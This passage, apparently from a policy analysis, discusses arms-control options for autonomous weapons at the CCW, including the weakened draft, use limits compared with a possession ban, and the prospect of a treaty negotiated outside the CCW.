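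A ban on possessing the weapons would keep armies from training with them or planning around them. The deletion of design and development from the draft in September moved it away from such a ban and towards limits on use, like those in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Limits on use may be the realistic choice for software, since no inspector could confirm that a government had deleted every copy. But they depend more on a clear line, such as "no autonomous attacks on people", and "appropriate human judgement" is too vague to provide one.

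The forum affects all of these choices. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to seek them outside the CCW, as Canada did for mines in 1997. They could write a stricter text there, and no single government could veto it. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out, so the treaty could influence them only through reputation.
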